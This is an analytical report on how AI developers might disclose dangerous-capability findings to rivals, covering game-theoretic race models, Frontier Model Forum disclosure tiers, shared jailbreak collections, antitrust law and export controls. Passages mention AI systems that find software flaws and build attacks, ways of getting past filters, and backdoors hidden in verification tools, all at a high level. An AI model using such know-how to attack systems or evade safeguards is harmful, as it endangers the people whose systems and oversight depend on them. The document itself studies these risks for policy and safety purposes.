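360 had started building its AI tools before Anthropic's announcement. Benincasa published an analysis of the company's recent claims on 22 April, 15 days after the announcement, which was too soon for 360 to have built such a system in response. Earlier in the year, 360 had said that it had AI tools for finding flaws and assembling attacks from them. It had credited an AI system with about half of the flaws it found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, and put the system's total at close to 1,000. Benincasa thought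 360's tools fell short of what Anthropic described, and compared them with Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of the work.

360 presented its tools at a regular conference, so the June launch date is not evidence of a reaction either. The Chinese regulator likewise released its guidance at the opening of an annual cybersecurity week.

The announcement may still have made 360 work faster. The company claimed about 1,000 flaws in April and 3,432 nine weeks later. If both figures count the same thing, it found roughly 270 a week over that period. A much lower rate before April would suggest that 360 had put more people and computers on the project. But better models or looser counting could also explain such a rise, and 360 has not published monthly figures.

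The kind of capability a firm pursues could also indicate whether the announcement changed its plans. Models were already good at finding flaws, and Anthropic's most surprising result concerned building attacks. A company that had changed its plans in response would probably have emphasised attacks that its AI could build alone. In June, 360 emphasised the number of flaws it had found, as it had in April. This is consistent with 360 continuing its earlier work under a more famous name, although it may have kept its best attack tools out of a public presentation.

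China's lack of access to Mythos explains Zhou's arguments better than it explains his product. He and the IDC analysts complained that Americans could use Mythos and the Chinese could not, and they objected to this more than to the model's existence. But if Anthropic had granted the request in Singapore, the Chinese government would probably still have wanted its own tools. The June order showed that Washington could cut off every foreign user in one evening, including those in allied countries. A state that depended on Mythos for its defence would have lost it for at least 18 days.

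The announcement is also hard to separate from the exclusion of China. Anthropic could not have excluded China from something nobody knew about, but it could hardly have given the model to dozens of organisations without word getting out. It could have announced the finding without naming its partners or calling for a decisive American lead, which would have caused less offence but left Chinese readers just as sure that the capability existed.

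Comparing countries could help show whether exclusion or the news alone drove the pursuit of such tools. Organisations in more than 15 countries gained access to Mythos from June, while many other countries had the same news but no access. If exclusion drove the pursuit, governments and companies without access should have started more projects to build such tools than similar ones with access. If the news alone was enough, both groups should have started them at about the same rate. The groups differ in wealth and in their relations with Washington, so the comparison would work best between countries similar in both.

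Dated records from inside China would be more direct evidence. Chinese public bodies publish many of their tenders, and a jump soon after 7 April in requests for AI tools that find flaws would suggest that the announcement prompted it. A jump only after 12 June would suggest a response to the export order, and a steady rise since 2025 would suggest work already under way. For the AI developers, it would help to know when Moonshot began testing whether its models could build attacks. It reported such a test for K3.1 Pro in October. If it introduced the test after April, Anthropic's warning may have had some of its intended effect.

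## What models of technology races say about revealing capabilities

The rivals that reacted to Claude Mythos had learned several things at once. In a mathematical model, a researcher can change one of those things and hold the rest fixed. Philosophers, economists and political scientists have modelled races to build a powerful and dangerous technology, and some of their models compare racers who know one another's abilities with racers who don't.

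A rival that receives a dangerous-capability finding learns the sender's position in the race and how dangerous the technology is. Most models of technology races deal only with position.

### Two teams and one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum $\mu$. It then chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

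Winning safely is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If another team wins safely, the loser gets $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. A team with $e = 0$ does not care who wins, while a team with $e = 1$ thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much safety the teams choose, once none of them can gain by changing its choice, under three assumptions about what they know. With two teams, and a ceiling of 1 on every safety level, the results are:

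- If nobody knows any capability, even their own, both choose $\mu/2e$.
- If each team knows only its own capability $x$, it chooses $x/(1+e)$.
- If both know both capabilities, the leader chooses $\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead.

The last result follows from what the laggard would gain by overtaking. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, so winning is worth at most $s - \Delta$ to it. Losing is worth $(1-e)s$. The two are equal when $s = \Delta/e$, so at that level the laggard gains nothing by overtaking and the leader has no reason to cut its safety further.

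The table gives the chance of disaster for some values of $\mu$ and $e$, calculated from their formulas.

| Maximum capability $\mu$ | Enmity $e$ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the top two rows, the race gets more dangerous each time the teams know more, which Armstrong and colleagues call an information hazard. When teams know only their own capabilities, a team takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. When both teams know each other's capabilities, any close race is dangerous, even between two strong teams. The bottom row shows an exception they point out. If enmity is low and capability matters little compared with cutting corners, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

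The risk in individual races can differ widely from these averages. For example, with the values in the bottom row, a leader with a capability of 0.9 that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. If both teams then learn that the rival is at 0.8, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2 and the risk doubles to 80%. If they learn that the rival is at 0.4, the leader takes every precaution and the risk falls to zero.

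### When the better team can lose

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added it to the model. Their racers are two states developing a military technology. State $i$ has a performance $k_i$, again its capability minus its safety, and wins with probability

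$$\frac{e^{m k_i}}{e^{m k_i} + e^{m k_j}}$$

Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, not enmity, which Emery-Xu and colleagues write as $\eta$. Decisiveness, $m$, measures how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. At $m = 0$, both developers are equally likely to win. At $m = 6$, a developer with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and as $m$ grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low when researchers still have to search widely for an idea that works.

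The model compares races in which states know nobody's capability, not even their own (no knowledge), only their own (private knowledge), or everyone's (public knowledge). No knowledge is never more dangerous than private knowledge. Whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on decisiveness, $m$. In one set of simulations, with $\mu = 1.44$ and $\eta = 0.9$, private knowledge was riskier when $m$ was below 6 and public knowledge was riskier when it was above 6.

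Revealing capabilities may show states that they are far apart, which leads them to compete less, or that they are close, which leads them to cut corners to win. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners hardly improves the odds of winning, so discovering a close race does little harm. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the work, concludes that the information hazard found in the 2013 model "only holds under high decisiveness". In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager infer that public knowledge seems to help at the early, uncertain stages of a technology. They warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

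### A wide gap and a narrow one

An example shows both effects. Two states each consider losing half as bad as a disaster ($\eta = 0.5$), both start out taking every precaution, and $m = 10$.

A laggard that is 0.1 behind has a 27% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.63. Cutting its safety by 0.1 makes the race even and raises its payoff to 0.70. For a laggard that is 0.5 behind, the same cut raises the chance of winning from 0.7% to 1.8% and the payoff from 0.503 to 0.507. The closer laggard therefore gains about 17 times as much from the cut.

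The leader reacts to the laggard's cuts with cuts of its own, and the process ends when neither can gain from another change. The next table shows the outcome of each race, and of the same races at $m = 2$.

| Decisiveness $m$ | Gap in capability | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 55% | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 1 | 1 | 0% |
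| 10 | 0.1 | 60% | 0.45 | 0.39 | 58% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 84% | 0.91 | 0.57 | 15% |

When decisiveness is low, both states take every precaution regardless of the gap in their capabilities, so revealing the gap changes nothing. When decisiveness is high, the narrow gap is almost four times as dangerous as the wide one.

Most of the safety in the wide race comes from the leader, which can take precautions because it knows how far ahead it is. The laggard takes far fewer. In a perfectly decisive race, the laggard's safety is only $1 - \eta$ times the leader's, so a laggard that thinks losing is as bad as a disaster ($\eta = 1$) takes no precautions, however far behind it is.

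When a leading developer announces a finding, the laggard learns about the leader's capabilities, but the leader learns nothing about the laggard's. OpenAI, for example, did not learn from its posts about Astra how far ahead of Google it was. The three settings leave out this one-sided case. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the states in their model cannot choose what to reveal, and they suggest voluntary disclosure and spying as extensions.

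Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with cases from the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which showed the Americans, who had not been hurrying, that the race was close. President Eisenhower gave the delayed American programme priority, and the first American satellite followed within four months. Also in October 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American intelligence could not check this, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had four, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous build-up.

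The missile case fits their argument only partly. The United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it learned it was far ahead. It may have feared that the Soviets would catch up, or the programme may have been hard to stop by then.

### Seeing a rival in time to respond

In these models, each racer chooses its level of safety only once, so it cannot respond to what a rival does. Two models from 2026 let racers respond, and in both, information can help them hold back.

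*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology at the same speed until each stops for good. While either is still advancing, a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and soon stop too.

If news of a stop arrives late, the firm that stops first loses ground while its rival races on, and racing forever can become self-sustaining. This happens when the average delay exceeds

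$$\frac{\lambda - \alpha + \beta}{r\alpha}$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate at which disaster strikes, $\alpha$ is the growth in a firm's profits from its own progress, $\beta$ is the loss from its rival's progress, and $r$ is the rate at which it discounts the future. With their values ($\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.25$ and $r = 0.1$) the limit is 15 units of time. Doubling $\lambda$ raises it to 35, so firms can tolerate slower news about each other when the technology is more dangerous.

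Faster news that a rival has stopped does not always help if a firm suspects that the rival will never stop. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If news takes three units of time on average to arrive, there is an equilibrium in which two willing firms both stop immediately. If it takes one unit, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, because each firm loses little by continuing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. At half a unit, a willing rival follows so quickly that stopping first is worthwhile again. A company that announces a pause along with a finding therefore needs its rivals to learn of the pause quickly and believe that it is real.

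Fudenberg and Koh (2026, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*) study the delay between building a model and deploying it. They assume that safety research advances at a fixed speed and that disaster becomes possible when the most advanced deployed model gets ahead of it. Each firm can race or keep pace with safety research, but its rival sees its progress only after the delay. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead that it keeps after its rival notices.

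Some invented numbers illustrate the effect of the lag in their formulas. Suppose firms discount future profits at 30% a year, a year's work at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 20% and cuts its rival's by 10%, and safety research advances at half of full speed. Let $h$ be the annual rate of disaster whenever a deployed model is ahead of safety research.

| Annual rate of disaster $h$ | Longest lag at which firms can keep to a safe pace |
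|---|---|
| Below 5% | None: they cannot, however short the lag |
| 6% | About 10 months |
| 8% | About three and a half years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example to an outside evaluator working inside the company. This favours announcements about unreleased models, such as OpenAI's about Astra. But seeing each other's progress makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it. In their model where firms see that progress after a lag, racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag is.

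### Doubt about whether the technology can be built

A finding can also remove a rival's doubt that a capability is achievable. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) set out to include this doubt in a model of two states. Each state either races towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of disaster for the winner, or pauses. The two important numbers are $\sigma$, the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and $C$, the harm from a disaster relative to the benefit of winning safely.

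Two equally capable states can sustain a pause if $C$ is high enough. If the winner takes everything, the formula requires a $C$ of at least 0.76 when $\sigma$ is 0.2 and at least 1.59 when $\sigma$ is 0.1. Greater certainty makes racing more attractive because a state that cuts corners can be surer of winning.

These thresholds determine what a message must do to leave a pause intact. Suppose both states estimate $C$ at 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.2, so a pause can hold. A finding then convinces them that superintelligence is within reach, and $\sigma$ drops to 0.1. The pause now survives only if the same finding also raises their estimate of $C$ by about 60%.

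However, $\sigma$ measures something slightly different from its label. In the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, one of the states always wins, so the technology is always possible. $\sigma$ is the inverse of Emery-Xu and colleagues' decisiveness parameter, $m$, so a $\sigma$ of 0.1 is the same as an $m$ of 10. The result is therefore further evidence that decisive races are dangerous, and only indirect evidence about feasibility.

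*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models a more literal version of this doubt. Two firms work on an invention that may be impossible, and they can learn whether it is possible only by trying. A firm that succeeds can disclose the invention or keep it secret. Suppose a firm starts with a 50% belief that the invention is possible and expects that, if it is, success would take a year on average. After two years of its own failures, the firm should lower that belief to 12%. A rival's disclosure would raise it to 100%. In the paper, though, disclosing the invention also gives it to the rival, whereas an AI developer can announce a finding without handing over its model.

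### Revealing position and revealing danger

If a message makes rivals think that a disaster would cost more, Emery-Xu and colleagues' model favours sending it. They show that expected safety rises, or at least does not fall, as the average cost of a disaster rises, in all three of their settings. Adding a disaster cost of $C$, measured in prizes, to the worked example gives a simple result for two equally capable states. Each chooses a safety level of

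$$s = \frac{2(1+C)}{m\,\eta}$$

up to a maximum of 1. With $m = 10$, $\eta = 0.5$ and $C = 0$, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. A warning that raises $C$ to 0.5 raises safety to 0.6 and cuts the risk to 40%.

The same message may also raise $m$. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high decisiveness with certainty about how research turns into results, which a proof of feasibility provides. If $m$ rises from 10 to 15, safety falls back to 0.4, cancelling the warning's benefit. Between equal rivals, a disclosure makes the race safer only if $1 + C$ grows by a larger proportion than $m\eta$. A finding that mostly describes the harm is likely to meet this condition, while one that mostly shows how quickly the ability improved with more training is likely to fail it. The net-value formula included a similar trade-off between warning and encouragement, but this version also shows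 why the balance depends on how the race works.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, in which the harm from a shared disaster cancels out, reaches the opposite conclusion. The models differ mainly in whether a racer can make a disaster less likely. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' race, each state's precautions set the probability of a disaster, so greater harm gives it a reason to take more of them. In the pre-emption model, a player can only deploy or wait, and waiting does not protect it from a disaster caused by its rival. A biological finding is closer to Emery-Xu and colleagues' case, since a developer that adds safeguards reduces the chance that its model helps someone make a weapon. A warning that nobody knows how to control a more powerful AI is closer to the pre-emption model.

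News of danger may do more good before companies have committed to building the capability. The pre-emption paper contrasts its result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, researchers at RAND, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Their players choose before the race begins, whereas in the pre-emption model the rival is already speeding up.

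The kind of danger matters too. In *Racing to Ruin*, a higher rate of disaster shortens the race if stopping removes the risk. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a risk that persists after everyone has stopped, as it would if dangerous models were already in public hands. A firm then stops only when the growth in its profits is no greater than

$$\frac{\lambda'}{r + \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the existing risk and $\lambda'$ is how fast it rises with further progress. Take a firm whose profits grow by 20% a year, with a discount rate of 10% and a risk that rises by 5 percentage points for each further year of progress. If the existing risk is 10% a year, the limit is 25% and the firm stops. If it learns that the existing risk is really 20%, the limit falls to 17% and it carries on, because it has less of a future left to protect. A warning should therefore make clear that the rival's next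 step would add to the danger, as well as how dangerous things already are.

All of these models fix the number of racers, but a disclosure may lead others to enter, as in the earlier example of a rival deciding whether to invest. In the 2013 model with public knowledge, $\mu = 1$, and $e = 1$, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites another recent model in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

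There is little direct evidence about whether people in a race respond more to the danger or to their position. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 172 pairs of people play a simple race game. In each round, a player chose a safe step or an unsafe one, which was 50% faster and paid more but raised the player's own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players chose the unsafe step about as often when the maximum was 60% as when it was 90%. They chose it more often when they had fallen behind or when their opponent had just chosen it.

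This suggests that news about position may have more influence than news about danger, which would be discouraging for anyone hoping to slow a rival with a warning. But Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned the analysis of position in advance, and each player risked only their own winnings. The experiment did not test how a developer would weigh harm to other people when responding to a biological finding.

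## What to tell, to whom and when

A developer that warns a rival about a danger also reveals its own position in the race, but it can control how much it discloses about both. It can leave out its scores, choose who reads the warning, and decide how long before a rival's release to send it.

### Three tiers of detail

The Frontier Model Forum has published the most developed guidance on how much to disclose. Its March 2025 brief applies tiered disclosure to biological tests.

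| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | The research question, the general method, the models tested, an example question without hazardous details, the main results and the study's limits |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers and key suppliers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, and how testers enhanced the model |
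| Private | Those responsible for safeguards, such as the developer and sometimes the government | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data and private test sets |

An alarming result can move information to a stricter sharing tier. For example, the Frontier Model Forum would normally have a report name the models tested, but not a model that readily gives harmful answers and has poor safeguards. It would keep complete threat models for the most severe scenarios mostly private, even within trusted networks. Once a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall risk level.

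That advice makes sense for keeping information from terrorists, but it gives little help to developers outside the trusted network. The brief lists "other AI model developers" as trusted without saying which ones. The phrase would cover a Chinese company that publishes its weights, though few of the Forum's members would trust such a company with a full threat model.

### The seven parts, rival by rival

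The right amount of detail depends on both the rival and the part of the finding. The table gives a reasonable default for each combination.

| Part | Domestic competitor | Foreign company | Foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare fact | Yes | Yes, if its model is near the threshold | Yes, if its defenders can act on it |
| Degree | A rough level | A rough level, if any | Only enough to show urgency |
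| Threat model | In confidence | The kinds of request to refuse | The kinds of system to protect |
| Test items | Through a shared body | Names of public tests | Names of public tests |
| Elicitation method | In confidence | The amount of effort | No |
| Training recipe | No | Only that nobody trained for the ability | No |
| Safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes, for security and containment |

A domestic competitor will usually learn the bare fact of a finding from a system card within months, so telling it early gives away little. Whether to tell a state depends largely on the kind of danger. A government can act on a cyber warning, but it might want a model that replaces scarce weapons experts.

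Saying how far a model has passed the threshold makes a warning more urgent. But a rival can use a precise score to work out how far behind it is. Judging by the race models, this knowledge is most dangerous when the race is close. A state can use the score to estimate what another country's hackers could soon do.

The best argument for sharing the threat model is that without it, a competitor may not know which stage of an attack the AI model helped with, and may build filters that watch for the wrong requests. When the finding concerns cyberattacks and the recipient would be a foreign state, the sender can often avoid sharing the threat model by reporting the flaws to the software's makers, since the patches will protect that state's computers too.

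Test questions lose their value if they end up in a recipient's training data. The Forum suggests developers might share private question sets through trusted networks. For foreign companies, Bucknall and colleagues point to early experiments with secure environments, in which a model can be tested without either side seeing the other's secrets.

Many of the experts whom the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but too many others objected for the Forum to recommend it. Publishing a method that testers use to find dangers can also help a rival improve its next model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks and which some developers now build into their products. The Forum's compromise is to publish only the number of hours spent on elicitation, or a general principle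 such as giving the model tools. Even the number of hours helps a rival interpret a result, because a low score after one afternoon of testing means very little.

Rivals don't need the training recipe to test or safeguard their own models, but it helps them to know whether the capability came from general training, as it did with Mythos Preview.

Safeguards are the easiest part to share, except for details of how to get past a filter, which belong in the private tier. The other exception is safety methods that also make a model more useful, and Bucknall and colleagues cite training on human feedback as an example. Isolation, access controls and monitoring are therefore safer to share with a rival than new training methods.

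### What American companies already share

The main private channel between American developers is a voluntary agreement that all the Forum's members signed in March 2025. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks;
- threats to models, such as attempts to steal or manipulate them;
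- "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm through weapons, hacking or a model's autonomy.

The last of these is a dangerous-capability finding under another name.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they receive only for listed purposes, such as testing their models, improving safeguards and detecting attacks, and building a stronger hacking model isn't one of them. Such a rule can keep a document inside a safety team, but it cannot stop managers from knowing that a competitor has succeeded, and that alone may change their plans.

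In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had successfully shared information of the kinds the agreement covers. It gave security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols as examples, but no capability findings. Members may have shared capability findings in secret, since confidentiality is the purpose of the channel. But jailbreaks are also much easier to share, because they threaten every company and no company can turn them into a product.

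The agreement leaves out every Chinese developer and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies. The Forum distinguishes sharing from incident reporting, in which a company must tell an authority about a specific event. It thinks voluntary channels are better suited to warning signs that fall short of an incident. A model that crosses a threshold in a laboratory has harmed nobody, so under this scheme its developer would choose whether to tell anyone.

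OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a more direct arrangement. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of an article in The Information, reports that the companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models for weaknesses and dangers. Each would have had access to models the other was already selling, but not unreleased ones, and each promised not to keep the other's data. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), the talks reached the contract stage before the companies dropped the plan for unknown reasons.

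Even if they had signed, the agreement would not have covered a model like Astra in August 2026, because Astra was still unreleased. The agreement would have given each company a second opinion on products already on the market, where a missed danger is harder to correct but still worth finding.

Ehsan, who writes for investors, suggests that such agreements are hard to reach because a tester with access to a rival's model could use its answers for distillation, and because a written warning creates evidence. Musk, who proposed something similar, said that the liability would be "enormous" if a company released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. That liability makes a warning harder to ignore, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer not to receive one.

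### Going through a third party

A third party can receive a finding and decide who else needs it. The US reporting system that a group of researchers proposed in 2024 would work this way, with three roles:

1. A finder, such as a developer, an outside tester or an independent researcher, reports evidence of a dangerous capability.
2. A coordinator, which would be a government office, collects the reports and passes on the important ones.
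3. Defenders, such as government agencies, AI companies and cloud providers, respond before the public finds out.

Reporting findings through a coordinator would have several advantages over sending a letter to a competitor. The coordinator could remove the sender's name and scores, so that recipients learned what to test for without learning who was ahead. It would also notice when several developers had reported the same ability, and could make one decision for all of them, so that the least cautious developer didn't decide for everyone.

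Experts interviewed for the proposal thought existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. Companies might then report everything to avoid liability, or too little if they doubted the law protected them. The proposal also built on reporting duties in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. An American government office could hardly serve as a neutral coordinator for Chinese companies.

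National AI institutes are another possible route. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorted what the British and American institutes know by whether they should pass it to their counterparts in an international network:

| Share by default | Decide case by case | Keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for tests and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Early research, risk forecasts, detailed test methods, results of pre-release tests once the model is out | Results of pre-release tests before the model is out, access to unreleased models, companies' secrets |

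Pre-release results are most useful to a rival that is about to release a similar model, yet Thurnherr would withhold them until the tested model is released. The institutes depend on companies for access, and a company that saw its results reach competitors might stop cooperating. A leaked result could also lead a competitor to a line of research that it hadn't thought promising. Thurnherr accepts that an institute might still share such information with one trusted ally. AISI and CAISI did not risk losing their own countries' developers' trust in this way when they tested Kimi K3, because the model's developer was from neither country.

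### Rival states

Bucknall and colleagues name four risks of working with a rival state on AI safety. Joint work may advance the world's best AI, help the rival catch up, expose national secrets unrelated to AI, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. The first two risks also apply between companies. The table summarises how the four risks apply to three kinds of work.

| Risk | Evaluations | Verification | Shared protocols |
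|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the best AI anywhere | Low, though a hard test can become a target | Low, if it only confirms existing claims | Low |
| Helping the rival catch up | High for elicitation methods and tests of dangerous abilities | Low, if both sides already know what they are checking | Low |
| Exposing other secrets | High for hacking, which may involve details of a country's networks | Possible, if inspectors see a data centre's security | Low, if the protocol avoids sensitive subjects |
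| Opportunity to do harm | Possible, if joint tests need access to models and test systems | Possible, if one side hides a backdoor in the tools | Low, though a state may push standards that favour it |

Neither side can know before an evaluation how sensitive the result will be. Bucknall and colleagues still don't rule out evaluations, and suggest starting with harmless subjects, such as whether a model gives false or biased answers.

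The Open Skies Treaty, which allows countries to photograph one another's territory from the air, suggests a way to share findings. The observers may use only sensors of an agreed resolution, so the country below knows in advance how much they can see. Two governments could similarly agree on a public test and a threshold score, and tell each other only whether any model in their country had exceeded it.

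Experts from the two countries already meet in unofficial "track II" dialogues. ChinaTalk cites a count of 12 between China and the West. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, examines what participants can discuss without leaking sensitive information. It identifies two dangers. "Proliferation" means spreading information about how to build AI systems with stronger offensive capabilities, or with capabilities that have both civilian and military uses. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" means revealing what one's own side can do. For example, a scientist who asks how the other side tests for a very specific ability may reveal that her laboratory has a model with that ability. It is therefore safer to agree on what a warning should contain before either side has a finding it wants to hide.

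Brookings (2026), which runs one of the longest of these dialogues with Tsinghua University in Beijing, says mutual interest has kept it going rather than mutual trust. Some Chinese scholars want to go further than Bucknall and colleagues advise. AI Safety in China reports that Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, has called for the two countries to exchange methods for evaluating and attacking their models. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes a camp in China that wants early-warning systems and wants to share information across borders before a catastrophe.

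Official talks between the United States and China have a poor precedent. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to Geneva in 2024 to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Washington should refuse to trade chips for safety promises. An American finding presented at such talks could easily become part of that bargaining.

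In September 2026 the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. They set the next round for November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Xinhua's brief report, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), matches them.

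None of these texts mentions capability findings or defines an incident. A government could raise a finding in the dialogue as a risk, but it would have to wait for the next round. The incident channel would presumably be faster, but a laboratory result that has harmed nobody probably would not count as an incident. IAPS researchers have been working on something broader, which Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* describes as a light but formal mechanism for both reporting incidents and sharing information. If the governments adopt it, they could settle whether such findings can be reported by listing a crossed threshold among the events that either side may report.

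### Antitrust law and export controls

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. A company that publishes a finding on its own has made no agreement. Competitors that swap safety results privately run some risk if the exchange also affects their prices or product plans. An agreement to delay a release carries the most risk because it keeps a product off the market, as a cartel would.

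The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill by Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would let companies exchange information about risks, including AI that could substantially help someone make biological or cyber weapons. It would also let them agree to delay or limit a model, provided they first told the Justice Department about the risk and the planned restriction. The notice would stay secret.

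The protection has strict conditions. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security, which is difficult when a delay also benefits its business. A recipient would have to use the information for security and have internal controls to prevent other uses. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop joint action that was likely to increase the overall risk.

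A company that warned a Chinese developer would find it hard to rely on the bill's exemption, because the bill lists the development of dangerous AI by certain foreign adversaries among the risks that companies may cooperate against.

Opinions differ on whether American companies need an antitrust waiver. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, argue that legal doubt deters legitimate cooperation. Senator Schiff's office (2026) quotes a supporter of the bill who says companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent" if it passed. But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company saw no need for a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also finds in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination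 Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more cooperation than the debate suggests.

The Trump administration has dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption, which would cover a coordinated slowdown, as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The senators' narrower bill may have a better chance. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported the attempt to attach it to the annual defence bill, but Claims Journal wrote in September that Congress was unlikely to pass any AI law by the end of the year.

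Much of this disagreement disappears if one separates warning a competitor from agreeing with it on what to do. A company that gives a warning and lets the competitor decide how to respond probably has little to fear from antitrust law. The antitrust exemption matters much more when companies agree to pause together.

Export controls limit what a developer may tell a rival. American rules cover certain technical know-how as well as goods, even if a company only emails it abroad. Bucknall and colleagues mention the Commerce Control List, which includes items such as encryption software. The controls generally do not cover public information. A private letter explaining how to draw out a model's hacking ability could therefore need a licence, but one that says only that the model has the ability and names a public benchmark should not.

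A developer worried about export rules may have a bad incentive to publish a detail for everyone rather than send it only to the foreign company that needs it. It would do better to ask its government before sending anything technical, or to leave the technical part out. China's draft controls of October 2026 cover some AI tools for hacking and could also restrict what a Chinese recipient sends back.

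### When to send a warning

A developer that waits until its safeguards work can share a fix along with the finding. The Forum's brief favours waiting for a model's specific weaknesses, which developers may share more widely once they have fixed them or after a set period, such as 12 months. But there may be no complete fix for a general ability, and a rival may release its own model in the meantime.

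Suppose a rival has a 10% chance each week of publishing its model's weights, after which a warning is useless to it. A warning alone is worth 4 units and a warning with safeguards is worth 6, but the sender needs four more weeks to finish the safeguards. The chance that the rival still hasn't published by then is $0.9^4$, or about 66%.

| Plan | Expected warning value |
|---|---|
| Warn now and send nothing later | 4.0 |
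| Wait four weeks and send everything | 3.9 |
| Warn now and send the safeguards in four weeks | 5.3 |

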